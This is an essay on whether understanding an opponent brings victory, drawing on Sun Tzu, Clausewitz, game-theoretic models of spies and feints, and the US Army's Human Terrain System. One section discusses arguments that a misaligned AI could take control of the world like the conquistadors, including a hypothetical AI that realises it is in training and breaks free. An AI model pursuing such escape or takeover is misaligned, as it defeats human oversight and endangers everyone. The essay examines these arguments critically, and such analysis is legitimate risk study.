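# Does Understanding an Adversary Better Lead to Strategic Success?

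## The question, and why arguments about AI takeover raise it

Military thinkers have long asked how much a side in a conflict gains by understanding its opponent, and historians, political scientists and game theorists have since studied the question with their own methods. The best-known answer is a line about the commander who knows both the enemy and himself, from *The Art of War*, an ancient Chinese treatise traditionally ascribed to the general Sun Tzu. The original Chinese describes safety from danger, although people tend to quote the line as a recipe for winning. Samuel Griffith's 1963 translation, as reproduced by the quotation archive WIST, reads "in a hundred battles you will not be in peril". Stanford University's *SŪNZĬ 孫子 BĪNG FĂ 兵法 ART OF WAR*, a translation with notes for students of classical Chinese, has "in a hundred battles will never be in danger".

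Neither version contains the word victory, and Stanford University's commentator thinks the omission is deliberate. Sun Tzu had ordinary words for winning and losing and used them in the next sentence, where he says that a commander who knows himself but not the enemy wins one battle for each one he loses. On this reading, knowledge averts danger but doesn't guarantee a win, and ignorance doesn't guarantee defeat, since an ignorant general may happen to face a worse one. The treatise isn't perfectly consistent about this. In one chapter Sun Tzu warns that a man may know how to conquer and still be unable to do it, but in a later one he comes much closer to promising victory to whoever knows both sides. He also doesn't discuss the commander who knows the enemy well but himself badly.

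In *On War*, written after years of fighting Napoleon, Carl von Clausewitz doubted that commanders could get reliable knowledge of the enemy. He defined information as "all the knowledge which we have of the enemy and his country" and judged most of it contradictory, false or doubtful. He thought fear made it worse, because frightened men multiply bad news, so he advised commanders to trust their own judgement and, when unsure, to lean toward hope.

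The scope of this verdict depends on the translation. Michael Howard and Peter Paret's edition, which most American officers read, has "most intelligence is false", while older English versions have "most reports are false". Rosello (1991), a US Army intelligence officer, sided with the older wording in *Clausewitz's Contempt for Intelligence*. The German word, *Nachrichten*, can mean intelligence, information, reports or news, and Rosello argued that Clausewitz was complaining about raw reports from the field, which commanders of the time had to sort out more or less alone. Paret, however, told Rosello that nobody in Clausewitz's day drew the distinction. Under either translation, Clausewitz and Sun Tzu disagree less than they seem to, because Sun Tzu was writing about the value of knowledge to a commander who has it, while Clausewitz was writing about how seldom a commander can be sure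 of having it.

### What counts as understanding, and as success

Understanding an adversary can mean four different things:

- knowing where the opponent is: the position of its troops, ships or leaders;
- knowing what it can do: its numbers, weapons and skill;
- knowing what it plans;
- knowing how its society and leaders think: whom they trust, what they fear, what they will put up with and what they will fight over.

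Intelligence, in the military sense, is the information a side gathers about an adversary, together with its analysis of that information. AI researchers also use the word for mental capacity, which is better called cognitive ability wherever the two meanings might be confused. Military intelligence often shows what an adversary can do without showing what it intends. A photograph of tanks near a border, for example, shows where they are and roughly what they can do, but not whether anyone means to send them across.

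Success also has two meanings. Tactical success means winning an engagement or completing an operation, while strategic success means achieving the political aim a side fought for. An army can clear the same valley of rebels every summer for ten years, succeeding tactically each time, and still fail strategically because the government it leaves behind falls within weeks of its departure.

In economics, the binding constraint is the factor in shortest supply, so that more of it improves the outcome while more of the others does not. If a bakery has one small oven, plenty of flour and a long queue of customers, a second oven will let it bake more bread, but more flour will not. The bakery still needs flour, and if the owner buys three more ovens, flour may become the binding constraint. A factor can therefore be necessary without being the binding constraint, and relieving one shortage can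 make a different factor binding.

Testing whether understanding leads to success requires judging understanding separately from the outcome. Suppose an occupying army spends five years mapping a province's clans, feuds and debts, then loses. Somebody will say the army never *really* understood the province, and cite the defeat as evidence. Had the army won, the same person could cite the same maps as proof of the value of local knowledge. If every defeat shows a lack of real understanding, then "understanding leads to success" is true by definition and can't be used to predict the next war. Victories invite the same mistake, since a winner's lucky guesses look like insight afterwards.

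To avoid circular reasoning, we should judge a side's understanding by what it knew before the outcome. Dated reports, forecasts and orders show what people believed at the time, and a historian can check those beliefs against the facts without considering who won. Some losers will turn out to have had excellent knowledge by this standard. If that were impossible, good understanding would imply success by definition, and there would be nothing to investigate.

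### Conquerors who started out knowing little

The question has recently also begun to interest people who worry about misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Some of them think such a system could take control of the world from humans. Others reply that it would need overwhelming technology or resources. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) answered this objection in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* by citing three conquests from the early sixteenth century.

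Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and within roughly two years he had brought down the Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, ambushed the emperor at a meeting and ruled through him for months. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Europeans, had seized the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, sometimes against opponents with more cannons. All three relied on local allies. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied native warriors.

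Kokotajlo wrote that the Spanish had known the Americas existed for only about two decades, and that Cortés went inland on rumours of a rich empire, with little idea of the weapons or tactics he would meet. Pizarro and Afonso were better informed, but they still had to find out on the spot who held power, who hated whom and what the local rules were. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region with "very little data about the world when the conquest begins", provided it has somewhat better technology and somewhat more strategic and diplomatic cunning. He attributed the cunning to experience, since the Spaniards and Portuguese had done this sort of thing before and it was new to their victims.

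He backed this with a thought experiment in which Cortés finds 500 local warriors, gives them all his equipment, trains them to use it expertly and leaves. Kokotajlo doubts they would take over Mexico, even though they would know the country far better than Cortés did. He allows that they might succeed with an exceptional commander.

This thought experiment is a good intuition pump but rather weak evidence, because nobody ran the experiment and it changes more than local knowledge. The 500 warriors would have belonged to a city with old enemies, so others might have been slower to join them. They also could not have posed as envoys of a mighty king across the sea, which Kokotajlo himself thinks may have been crucial in getting the Spaniards an audience. The thought experiment does make it plausible that local knowledge and good weapons aren't enough.

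What Kokotajlo calls the conquistadors' "cunning" includes a sense of which outrages the locals would tolerate and when the Spaniards could get away with breaking their word. That is knowledge of how a society and its leaders think. If the Spaniards had it, they were less ignorant than the essay suggests (historians describe how much Cortés learned from interpreters and allies once he was ashore). If the main evidence that they had it is that their gambles succeeded, the argument is circular, because it infers the victors' understanding from their victory. The safest reading is that *starting* knowledge did not limit these men much, though how fast they learned may have mattered a great deal.

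Kokotajlo acknowledged that he wrote the essay from Wikipedia articles. He then took up a long nineteenth-century history of the conquests and, in *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, recorded what he expected to conclude from it, with probabilities. He said he did this to keep himself from rationalizing the facts afterwards to fit what he already thought. He had been 90 per cent confident that Cortés had significantly more relevant information than the Aztec leaders, but became less sure because Aztec scouts and messengers had followed Cortés closely from his first arrival in their territory. The Aztecs therefore knew where he was but not what his men could do. They had no experience of fighting at night, underrated cannons and boats until they had seen them used, and never quite learned to hold off horsemen with pikes. The Incas were worse off, because they had heard nothing of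 what had happened to the Aztecs, while Pizarro had interviewed Cortés in person.

The Spaniards knew little, but their opponents knew less about the things that decided battles and ambushes, and that gap may have been what mattered. Not everyone would trust the history he used, either. One reader objected that its author wrote before much of the documentary evidence was available.

The heaviest criticism of the essay was about disease. Matthew Barnett, among others, objected that smallpox and other Old World infections had wrecked the American empires, so the conquests were little evidence about technology or strategy. Barnett pointed out that Africans shared much of the Europeans' immunity, and that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that an empire that had lost nine tenths of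 its people would still have outnumbered Cortés's forces many times over. Barnett thought this comparison of numbers missed the point, because a society that loses so many people also loses its chain of command and may stop functioning altogether.

Kokotajlo at first conceded part of the point by adding a caveat to the essay: "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." After reading three large history books, he withdrew the caveat and declared his original claims correct. His strongest evidence is that, by the account he read, Cortés had effectively ruled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived, and the epidemic killed Cortés's Tlaxcalan allies as well as his enemies. Kokotajlo judged that without the disease Cortés would still have had a better than one in ten chance, and possibly better than one in two. That is one reader's estimate, and Barnett's point still largely holds for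 Peru, where an epidemic had helped start the civil war that Pizarro encountered. But the dispute matters less to the question of knowledge than one might expect, because superior prior knowledge of Mexico did not cause the Aztecs' defeat, whether they fell to steel, diplomacy or smallpox.

### The argument from what AI already knows

Later writers continued to use the precedent. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* builds on the point that the conquistadors needed no magic. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* uses Cortés as a model for rival AIs, but acknowledges that the comparison assumes, among other things, that alignment fails and that no AI immediately gains an overwhelming lead.

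In 2020, Kokotajlo imagined a dangerous AI that might start out nearly as ignorant as Cortés, who had only rumours to go on. It would have worked out that it was in a training environment, broken free, and inferred only a few general facts about its makers. The language models people now worry about, by contrast, learn from an enormous record of human life, including histories, manuals, speeches, diaries and decades of online arguments. One could therefore argue that if small forces could conquer empires they knew almost nothing about, a misaligned AI that knows us intimately must be even more dangerous, and that the conquest analogies understate the threat.

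Douglas Rushkoff makes a similar argument in *How We Taught Technology to Program Humans*. He likens the consumer internet to the Catholic missions of the Spanish Empire, whose priests did what amounted to anthropological research ahead of the conquistadors. He is worried about AIs that manipulate people on behalf of whoever programs them, rather than about misalignment, but he too describes study followed by conquest. That sequence doesn't fit Cortés well, since he defeated the Aztecs without any missionary having studied them for him first.

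Better knowledge makes a conqueror more dangerous only where it changes the result. If conquerors who knew very little still won, ignorance was not what limited them, and knowing more would not obviously have made them more formidable. This is a difficulty for the argument, because the same cases cannot show both that conquerors can win without knowledge and that more of it would be decisive.

The two halves of the argument are in tension, because a chance of success cannot exceed one. If Cortés's chance was one in ten, perfect knowledge could have multiplied it by ten at most. If it was one in two, knowledge could at most have doubled it. The better the chances of ignorant conquerors were, the more impressive the precedent is, but the less knowledge can add to the danger.

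This doesn't refute the argument, because better understanding might still have helped. Cortés nearly lost everything in 1520, when the Aztecs rose against his men and the Spaniards fought their way out of the capital with heavy losses. According to *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, the Spaniards had provoked the uprising by massacring nobles at a festival while Cortés was away. Perhaps they would have held back if they had better understood what the festival meant. Or perhaps they understood it well enough but lacked discipline, in which case knowing more about Aztec religion would not have helped. We would need evidence from before the massacre to tell which explanation is right.

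Knowledge and force may also be complements, meaning that each is more useful when the other is present. The 500 warriors of the thought experiment had local knowledge but, in Kokotajlo's view, could do little with it. The same knowledge might be very useful to someone with allies, ships and a plan. If so, an AI might gain a lot from knowing people well if it had enough money, machinery and human helpers, but would gain little if it was short of any of these.

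The kind of knowledge the AI has also matters. Human writing contains a lot about how societies and leaders think and a fair amount about what armies and governments can do, but far less about where a particular submarine is tonight or what a cabinet secretly decided this morning. A misaligned AI would have to gather that information the way any general does, and would face the difficulty Clausewitz described of telling true reports from false ones.

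## What game theory says about the value of knowing an opponent

A commander deciding whether to pay for better reports needs some idea of what they would be worth, and decision theorists have a formula for this. Suppose she must choose one action and may first receive a signal, such as a scout's report. The value of information is her expected payoff when she can wait for the signal, minus her expected payoff when she has to choose without it. (An expected payoff is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable they are.)

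V = Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ E[u(a) | s] − maxₐ E[u(a)]

Here s is a signal, P(s) is the probability of receiving it, a is an action and u(a) is the payoff from that action. In the first term the decision-maker picks the best action for each signal, while in the second she picks a single action without seeing a signal.

A free signal can't have a negative value for someone who faces no opponent, because she can ignore it and do what she would have done anyway. Its value is zero if no signal would change her action, as when a person who carries an umbrella every day gets an excellent weather forecast.

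The statistician David Blackwell proved that adding noise to a signal never raises a lone decision-maker's expected payoff. In *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014), Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues start from his result and ask what changes when there are other players. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Frank Ramsey had anticipated him in an unpublished note, and so had Janina Hosiasson in 1931, according to Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024).

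All this assumes that observing something doesn't change it. That is true of the weather, but an enemy who finds out he is being watched may well move. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* lists this among the main differences between competition and decisions made alone.

### Two sites and one guard

An attacker has one unit and will strike either a port or a bridge. The defender also has one unit, so she can guard only one of the two sites. If she guards the site he strikes, she stops the attack; otherwise it succeeds. She thinks the two sites are equally likely targets, so her chance of stopping the attack is 1/2 whichever one she guards. If a spy tells her the target, her chance rises to 1. The value of knowing the attacker's plan is this increase in her chance, 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

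If the attacker gets a second unit, he can strike both sites at once. A defender who must hold both then fails whether or not she knows his plan, so the spy is worth 0 − 0 = 0. If instead the defender gets the second unit, she guards both sites and stops the attack every time, so the spy is worth 1 − 1 = 0. Knowledge helps her only between these extremes, when she can stop an attack at a site she guards but can't guard every site.

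More force can raise the value of knowledge or eliminate it, depending on whether it makes a side stronger in one place or lets it be in more places. Suppose a guard at the right site stops the attack with probability f rather than with certainty. The defender's chance of stopping the attack is f/2 without the spy and f with him, so the spy is worth f/2. A better guard therefore makes the spy more valuable, which means the two are complements. But a second guard at the other site makes the spy redundant, because both sites are then guarded.

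A spy may also be wrong. If he names the true target with probability q and the defender follows his advice, her chance of success is q, so the spy is worth q − 1/2. A spy who is right 80% of the time is therefore worth 0.3, while guessing adds nothing.

A spy who does better than chance can still be useless. Suppose an attacker strikes a port 70% of the time and a bridge 30% of the time, and the defender can guard only one. Without a spy, she guards the port and is right 70% of the time. Now suppose she hires a spy who is right 60% of the time, whichever target the attacker chooses. When he says "bridge", the port is still the more likely target, because the probability that the attacker is going for the port and the spy is wrong (0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28) is higher than the probability that the attacker is going for the bridge and the spy is right (0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18). She should guard the port whatever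 he says, so his reports don't improve her chances. They would help only if he were right more than 70% of the time.

This is why the amount of information a side holds is a poor guide to what that information is worth. Bertschinger and colleagues proved that in almost any game, some small change in what a player observes would give her fewer bits of information but a higher expected payoff. In our example, the one bit that identifies the site is worth 1/2 to the defender, while extensive knowledge of the attacker's country is worth nothing to her, at least for this decision, if it leaves her guessing between port and bridge.

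### Feints and poisoned reports

The example so far assumes the attacker hasn't noticed the spy. Once he does, he can feed the spy false information. If he controls everything the spy reports and the defender still trusts it, he can have the spy report "port" and then strike the bridge. Her chance of guarding the right target falls to 0, which is worse than if she had no spy. When she catches on, she goes back to tossing a coin, so her chance returns to 1/2 and the spy no longer helps her.

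An attacker can achieve this without controlling every report. *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2024) analyzes the case where the attacker replaces only some of a spy's genuine reports with lies and the defender can't tell which. If genuine reports are right with probability q and the attacker replaces a fraction d of them, the defender's accuracy falls to (1 − d)q. With q = 0.8, replacing three reports in eight lowers accuracy to 1/2, which makes the spy useless even though most of his reports are genuine. An attacker who can replace more than that shouldn't lie every time, because the defender could profit by acting as if each report were false. An attacker who controls all the reports does best to tell the truth half the time.

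Hendricks and McAfee's *Feints* models an attacker who divides his force between two places, one of which matters more, and a defender who gets an imperfect signal of where that force is before dividing hers. If the signal is noisy, the attacker always sends his main force to the place that matters more and makes a small effort to mislead her. If the signal is revealing, he has to randomize between committing everything to the real objective and sending most of his force to the other place as a diversion while a smaller force makes a stealth attack. A risk-neutral defender then learns nothing from the signal about which place matters more. She reacts to it anyway, because if she stopped, he would have no reason to feint, and the signal would become informative again.

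An attacker whose movements are already easy to see prefers them to be even more visible, because that makes a diversion more convincing.

Hendricks and McAfee's real-world example is Operation Fortitude, the deception that covered the Allied landings in Normandy in 1944. The Allies invented an army group under General Patton, built inflatable tanks and dropped more bombs on Calais than on Normandy. The Germans took Normandy for the feint and kept 19 divisions at Calais, waiting for an attack that never came. They had plenty of information about Allied preparations, much of which harmed them.

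A defender with a good secret source also risks exposing it by using it. Each time she turns up at the right site, the attacker has more reason to suspect a leak. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy who in each period either acts boldly and is found out, or holds back and lets the target grow less suspicious. As suspicion fades, the target communicates more truthfully, and acting boldly becomes more tempting. To keep such a source, its owner therefore has to pass up some of the successes it makes possible.

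In Kuhle's main model, both sides prepare a move, receive a noisy signal about the other's preparations, and fight only if both signals are favourable. Otherwise they draw up new plans. If each side reads the other correctly two times in three, each wins half the battles, so neither gains an advantage. If one side's accuracy rises to three in four while the other's stays the same, it wins 60 per cent. A commander who forgets that the enemy also has scouts will expect to win as often as her own scouts are right, and will be too eager to fight.

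Freedom of action matters more in this model than that modest gain in accuracy. If both sides' scouts are again right two times in three, a side that can force a battle whenever it likes wins two battles in three. If it can also avoid battle whenever the enemy wants to fight, as Kuhle suggests the Huns often did, it wins four in five.

### What there is to gain from modelling an opponent

Opponent modelling means predicting a particular opponent's moves in order to exploit them. In the two-site game, the attacker can make this pointless by tossing a coin to choose a site. Even if the defender knows him well and knows he will toss a coin, she will be right only half the time unless she sees how it landed.

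Kuhle quotes a tennis story that shows the difference. Andre Agassi noticed that Boris Becker stuck out his tongue before serving, and that its position gave away where the ball would go. Agassi therefore didn't need to understand how Becker thought to predict the serve. Becker, who didn't know about the clue, used to tell his wife that Agassi seemed to read his mind.

The attacker's equilibrium strategy is to toss a fair coin. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The two-site game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent, however well she knows the person using it. She can gain from modelling him only to the extent that he departs from that strategy. If the attacker strikes the port seven times in ten, a defender who always guards the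 port stops him 70 per cent of the time instead of 50. But this makes her predictable, and if he notices, he can strike the bridge every time and she will never stop him. Designers of poker programs face the same choice between playing safe and exploiting weak opponents.

Even knowing what the attacker wants doesn't help much. Suppose both sides value the port at 2 and the bridge at 1. In equilibrium, the defender guards the port two times in three, and the attacker strikes it only one time in three. A defender who learned that the attacker valued the port more, and so expected an attack there, would be wrong two times in three.

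*Cognitive Empathy in Conflict Situations* (Gauer and Kuzmics, 2017) studies this kind of understanding more generally, in games like matching pennies, where no pair of predictable choices satisfies both sides. Each player knows which outcomes the opponent prefers but not how strongly, and can secretly find out for a small fee.

If both players always paid to learn the other's preferences, each would know enough to randomize so precisely that the other was indifferent between all her actions, and neither would gain anything by paying. If neither paid, opponents with different preferences would usually behave in predictably different ways, and it would be worth paying to find out which kind one faced. So in equilibrium players learn about each other some of the time but not always, even as the fee shrinks towards zero.

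These limits protect only players who really do play their equilibrium strategies. Most people have habits, and a habit is worth studying.

In zero-sum games, more information can't hurt a player, as *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (2020) and *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* prove in general form. Even if the attacker knows all about the spy, the defender can ignore the spy's reports, toss a coin and be sure of 1/2. She does worse only if she mistakenly trusts corrupted reports.

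### Chicken with an informed player

That guarantee fails when the two sides' interests partly overlap, as they usually do outside games. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) says that rigid zero-sum structures suit chess or poker but are atypical of markets and diplomacy. In most wars, too, both sides want to avoid some of the same outcomes.

The standard example is Chicken. Ann and Bob drive towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

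| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ann goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If neither can see what the other is doing, there is an equilibrium in which each swerves half the time. Ann then gets an average of (3 + 1)/2 = 2 from swerving and (4 + 0)/2 = 2 from going straight, so she has no reason to change, and neither does Bob.

If Ann can see Bob's move before she makes hers, and Bob knows this, he goes straight because he knows she will then swerve and get 1 rather than go straight and get 0. Bob gets 4, and Ann gets 1 less than the 2 she averaged when she couldn't see his move. If Bob doesn't know that she can see his move, he still swerves half the time. Ann goes straight when he swerves and swerves when he goes straight, for an average of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, so the same knowledge gains her 1/2 when it is secret.

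Brams found in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* that omniscience hurts in this way in six of the 78 distinct games in which two players have two choices each and rank all four outcomes. In these games, too, the harm depends on the other player knowing about the omniscience. The harm may be more common in international crises than in this list of games, because crises are not a random sample of the list and many analysts have thought that the most dangerous ones resemble Chicken.

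Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argued that information itself never harms the player who has it. He objected to comparing the equilibria of two different games, one with an informed player and one without, and proved that if both possibilities belong to one larger game, a player can't be worse off when hers is the only information that improves. Gauer and Kuzmics explain that the opponent can't tell whether she received the better signal, so his behaviour stays the same and she is in the position of a lone decision-maker. That seems right, but it doesn't help Ann, because Bob can tell whether she is informed.

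Ann's loss also depends on which equilibrium we compare against. Chicken without observation has two other equilibria, in which one driver always goes straight and the other always swerves. Being known to see lowers Ann's payoff by 3 if she would otherwise have gone straight, but doesn't change it if she would have swerved. Bertschinger and colleagues point out that when there are several equilibria, the choice of which two to compare is arbitrary.

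The paper also gives an example that avoids the problem. Two firms choose how much to produce. Production is free, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If the second firm's manager can see the first firm's output before choosing, the first firm makes 6, and the second firm's best response is to make 3, which earns it 9. The second firm's manager would like to promise to ignore what she sees and make 4 as before, but nobody would believe her, because once the first firm has made 6, making 4 would earn her firm less than making 3.

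Business spying can work the same way. *Industrial Espionage with a Noisy Intelligence*, by Tauman and Barrachina, models a firm that spies on a monopolist while deciding whether to enter its market. In the model, when both firms know how accurate the spying is, perfect spying benefits the monopolist, and the entrant would prefer a less accurate spy. The opposite is true when only the entrant knows.

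Ordinary people seem to understand this. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025) let paired subjects decide whether to learn, for free, which of two games they were about to play, and told each one what the other had decided. Subjects recognized that visibly declining to learn could make the other person more cooperative. The experimenters could tell each subject what the other had chosen, but a government that announced it had stopped spying on a rival would have more trouble proving it.

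The value of information also depends on who else learns it. In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), Hirshleifer concluded that a community of identical people should pay an outsider nothing to tell all of them at once which future would come about, although one of them, told alone, could have profited by trading with the rest. In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (1990), Kamien, Tauman and Zamir studied a "maven" who knows something relevant to a game he isn't playing, and worked out which outcomes he can bring about by choosing what to tell the players. In the two-site game, a maven who knew the target could sell that information to the defender or sell his silence to the attacker, and each should be willing to pay up to half the value of the site.

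In *Positive value of information in games*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues identified a class of games in which better information always helps everybody. These are roughly the games where a single outcome is best for all the informed players, a condition that fits allies better than enemies.

Enemies may still benefit from prediction in particular games, and Brams and Kilgour (2017) argue in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games* that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was one. In their model, the Soviet leaders either withdraw their missiles or keep them, and the Americans either blockade the island or bomb it. The Soviets get 4 for keeping the missiles under a blockade, 3 for withdrawing under a blockade, 2 for withdrawing under bombardment and 1 for keeping the missiles under bombardment. The Americans would rather bomb if the missiles stay and blockade if they go. If the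 Americans predict the Soviet choice correctly with probability p and act on the prediction, withdrawing earns the Soviets 3p + 2(1 − p) and keeping the missiles earns them p + 4(1 − p), so withdrawing is better when p exceeds 1/2. Both sides then have a good chance of reaching the compromise of withdrawal and blockade, because the Soviets know that the Americans can predict them.

The Soviets rank the outcomes in this game as they would in Chicken, but the Americans prefer to blockade if the missiles go and bomb if they stay, the reverse of their preferences in Chicken. Brams and Kilgour support this change with statements by the Kennedy brothers, but they already knew how the crisis had ended when they chose the game. Their account shows how American predictability could have led the Soviets to compromise, but it is only weak evidence that it did.

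### When knowledge should decide a contest

Under these models, knowledge of an opponent should be decisive when a side would probably have chosen wrongly without it, has enough force to win in the right place but not to cover every place, and can get there in time. The opponent must also be unaware of the leak or too committed to change course. American commanders were in roughly this position at Midway in 1942, whereas the British on Crete a year earlier lost the island despite knowing a great deal about the German plan.

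The models assume that the defender knows how accurate the spy is, which real commanders have to guess. If she believes he is right eight times in ten and he is right only four times in ten, following him lowers her chance of success from 0.5 to 0.4. Blackwell and Good proved only that free information can't lower her expected payoff as she calculates it, so their results don't rule this out. Clausewitz complained that commanders can't do this calculation because they don't know which reports to believe. The models also assume that the defender knows from the start that there are only two sites. A real commander may be attacked at a third that hadn't occurred to her, and a spy won't help if she never thought to ask him about it.

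Each side in these games is also a single person who sees the signal, understands it and acts. Brams and Kilgour acknowledge that treating the superpowers this way is a simplification. In a real government, the clerk who reads the intercepted message may never meet the minister who can move the fleet.

Our defender gets a payoff of 1 for stopping the attack, which is only a tactical success. The formula measures the value of knowledge for whatever goal the payoffs represent, so a high value here doesn't mean that knowing her opponent would help her win the war.

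Finally, the players' wishes are fixed, so the defender can use an understanding of the attacker only to guess where he will strike. An occupying army that studies a valley may also find ways to change what people there want. If its officers learn that young men join the rebels because a corrupt judge took their families' land, they can try to get the land back, and fewer attackers may then come to either site. In principle the formula covers this too, since returning the land is another action with an expected payoff, but the hard part is thinking of the action and estimating what it would achieve.

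## The Human Terrain System in Iraq and Afghanistan

Between 2007 and 2014, the US Army's Human Terrain System sent small teams that included social scientists to live with brigades in Iraq and Afghanistan. The teams asked local people how their communities worked and told commanders what they had learned. The program's name reflected the theory that an officer should know the people of an area as well as its hills and roads.

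The teams collected sociocultural knowledge, which covers a population's social structure, economy, customs and loyalties. This knowledge falls under knowing how a society and its leaders think, though most of it concerned ordinary people rather than the rebels. The two groups are hard to separate in counterinsurgency, a government's or occupier's campaign against armed rebels who live among the population. For example, a farmer deciding whether to warn a patrol about a bomb may be a cousin of the person who planted it.

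### What the Army thought it was missing

Kipp, Grau and colleagues (2006), who worked at the Army office that designed the program, complained that military intelligence still collected the information needed for battles between regular armies, such as the enemy's units, positions and equipment. A commander who wanted to know about clans, farming or local politics had to invent his own way of finding out. When his brigade went home, his successor usually started from nothing.

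The anthropologist Montgomery McFate had made a similar case in a 2005 article, arguing that military planners keep falling short of complete success because they don't fully understand their adversaries' cultures (Pierce and Kerr, 2012, *The Human Terrain System in Northeast Baghdad*). The same year, she and Andrea Jackson proposed an organization to supply the missing knowledge. Drawing on their proposal, Sansom (2014, *Lost in Translation*) describes the Army's existing cultural programs as scattered, underfunded and hard for commanders to reach.

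Sims argues in *The Human Terrain System* (2015) that the threat of roadside bombs may have helped the program get funded more than any theory did. The study draws on more than twenty interviews with people who had worked on the program, worked with it or criticized it. The Army knew little about the networks of people behind the bombs, and in an atmosphere of crisis it was willing to try almost anything. The program began within the Pentagon's organization for defeating roadside bombs.

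Kipp and colleagues modelled the Human Terrain System on a program from the Vietnam War that had combined intelligence-gathering with rural development. They planned teams of five: an experienced officer as leader, two specialists in the region and its culture, and two people with a background in military intelligence to question returning patrols and manage the data. The cultural specialist was to be an anthropologist or sociologist who spoke the local language well enough to do research in it. Experts in the United States would answer questions the team couldn't. When a brigade left, the team and its database would stay to help the next one, so that the Army wouldn't lose what it had learned each year.

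The first team joined a brigade of about 3,000 soldiers in Khost, in eastern Afghanistan, in February 2007. The plan was to try out a handful of teams for two years, but commanders liked the idea. *Turnaround* (Green, 2015) reports that within a year the requirement had risen from five teams to 26, and the annual cost from $20 million to more than $100 million. *Human Terrain at the Crossroads* (Price, 2017) counts 31 teams of five to nine people and puts the total cost at up to $800 million by the time the program closed in September 2014.

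### Ten-minute conversations in Tissa Nissan

Nicholas Krohley, whose work Sims describes at length, arrived in south-eastern Baghdad in February 2008 as his team's social scientist. The brigade there was responsible for three districts, two of them fairly calm. In the third, Tissa Nissan, bombs were killing American soldiers, Iraqis were killing each other, and the local council hardly met. Nobody at headquarters could explain the difference. Krohley knew a good deal of Iraqi history, but it didn't explain the difference either. So the team leader stayed on the brigade staff, and the others joined companies in the neighbourhoods, often alone.

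He began by interviewing American soldiers, many of whom had been in the area for nearly two years, and used their impressions to write four-page profiles of the neighbourhoods. The points on which the soldiers disagreed or knew nothing became his questions for Iraqis. His best opportunity to ask them came that summer, when the Iraqi police began searching houses for illegal weapons while American soldiers looked on. Each search gave him about ten minutes with a family, and he might have 30 or 40 conversations in a day. At first people complained about the electricity, or he spent the time explaining who he was. He learned more once he asked narrower questions, about where people had come from, how they had got there and what their neighbourhood was like.

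An explanation gradually emerged. The state had built eastern Baghdad as planned communities organized by profession, so one neighbourhood could differ greatly from the next. Saddam Hussein's government had killed or co-opted Tissa Nissan's communal leaders, and after the invasion sectarian violence had driven families out of some areas and into others. Frightened people stayed indoors, and many didn't know their neighbours. The Americans therefore had nobody with authority to work with, and strangers could drive in, fire a few mortars and leave. The district also lay next to Sadr City, most of which American troops had agreed to stay out of in May 2008. Insurgents from there now came to Tissa Nissan to find Americans to attack.

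This account conflicted with what the Army was doing. In western Iraq, American units had worked with tribal sheikhs against al-Qaeda with apparent success, and according to Krohley, everyone in the Army then had orders to find the local sheikh. His team reported that Tissa Nissan had no sheikh. It also expected the Sons of Iraq, neighbourhood guards paid by the Americans, to fail there and thought the district councils could achieve little.

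The team presented its findings at the brigade's nightly briefing about once every two weeks. It was allotted five slides and five minutes, and perhaps seven or eight of the roughly 50 people in the audience cared. The first briefing, on how eastern Baghdad was built, won the team some goodwill. But the Americans had already decided to rely on the Sons of Iraq and the councils, hand over security to the Iraqi government and bring troops home. Sims concludes that the team helped the brigade understand why things were happening but could not change the brigade's strategic direction or how it arranged its operations.

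By the formula for the value of information, a finding that can't change any decision has no value, even if it is true. For example, the Army knew quite precisely where many of the mortars were fired from, and Krohley could explain why those places, which were full of displaced families, suited the people firing them. But the Army couldn't fire back into a camp of displaced families without committing an atrocity. Understanding the camp better might have suggested another response, such as policing it, but that would have required someone to supply the police.

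### More than thirty interviews in Babaji

Ryan Evans, an American civilian, worked with British forces in Helmand, in southern Afghanistan. In spring 2011 he was with a patrol in Babaji, which insurgents had controlled until a few months earlier. The patrol was crossing a wheat field because the footpaths might be mined. An angry man shouted that the British wanted farmers to grow wheat instead of opium poppies, but then the British walked all over the wheat. The aid program that was supposed to reward farmers for switching crops had given Babaji nothing for a year.

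Sims explains how Evans's team turned conversations into information a commander could use. The team first asked each British battle group what it wanted to know about the population and reviewed the official list of questions its commander needed answered. It then searched the British files, wrote a research plan and gave the battle group a chance to change it. After that, team members spent a few days to two weeks with patrols, walking through villages and fields and talking with anyone willing. It was too dangerous to use a proper sampling method.

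Each finished report had an appendix with basic facts about the people interviewed, so that officers could check where a claim came from. Evans didn't want them to treat his work as "social science as sorcery". The intelligence staff reviewed each report and released it to the whole brigade. The team leader could then brief the brigadier of one brigade, and with the next brigade the team could also talk directly to the brigadier, the chief of staff and the colonels.

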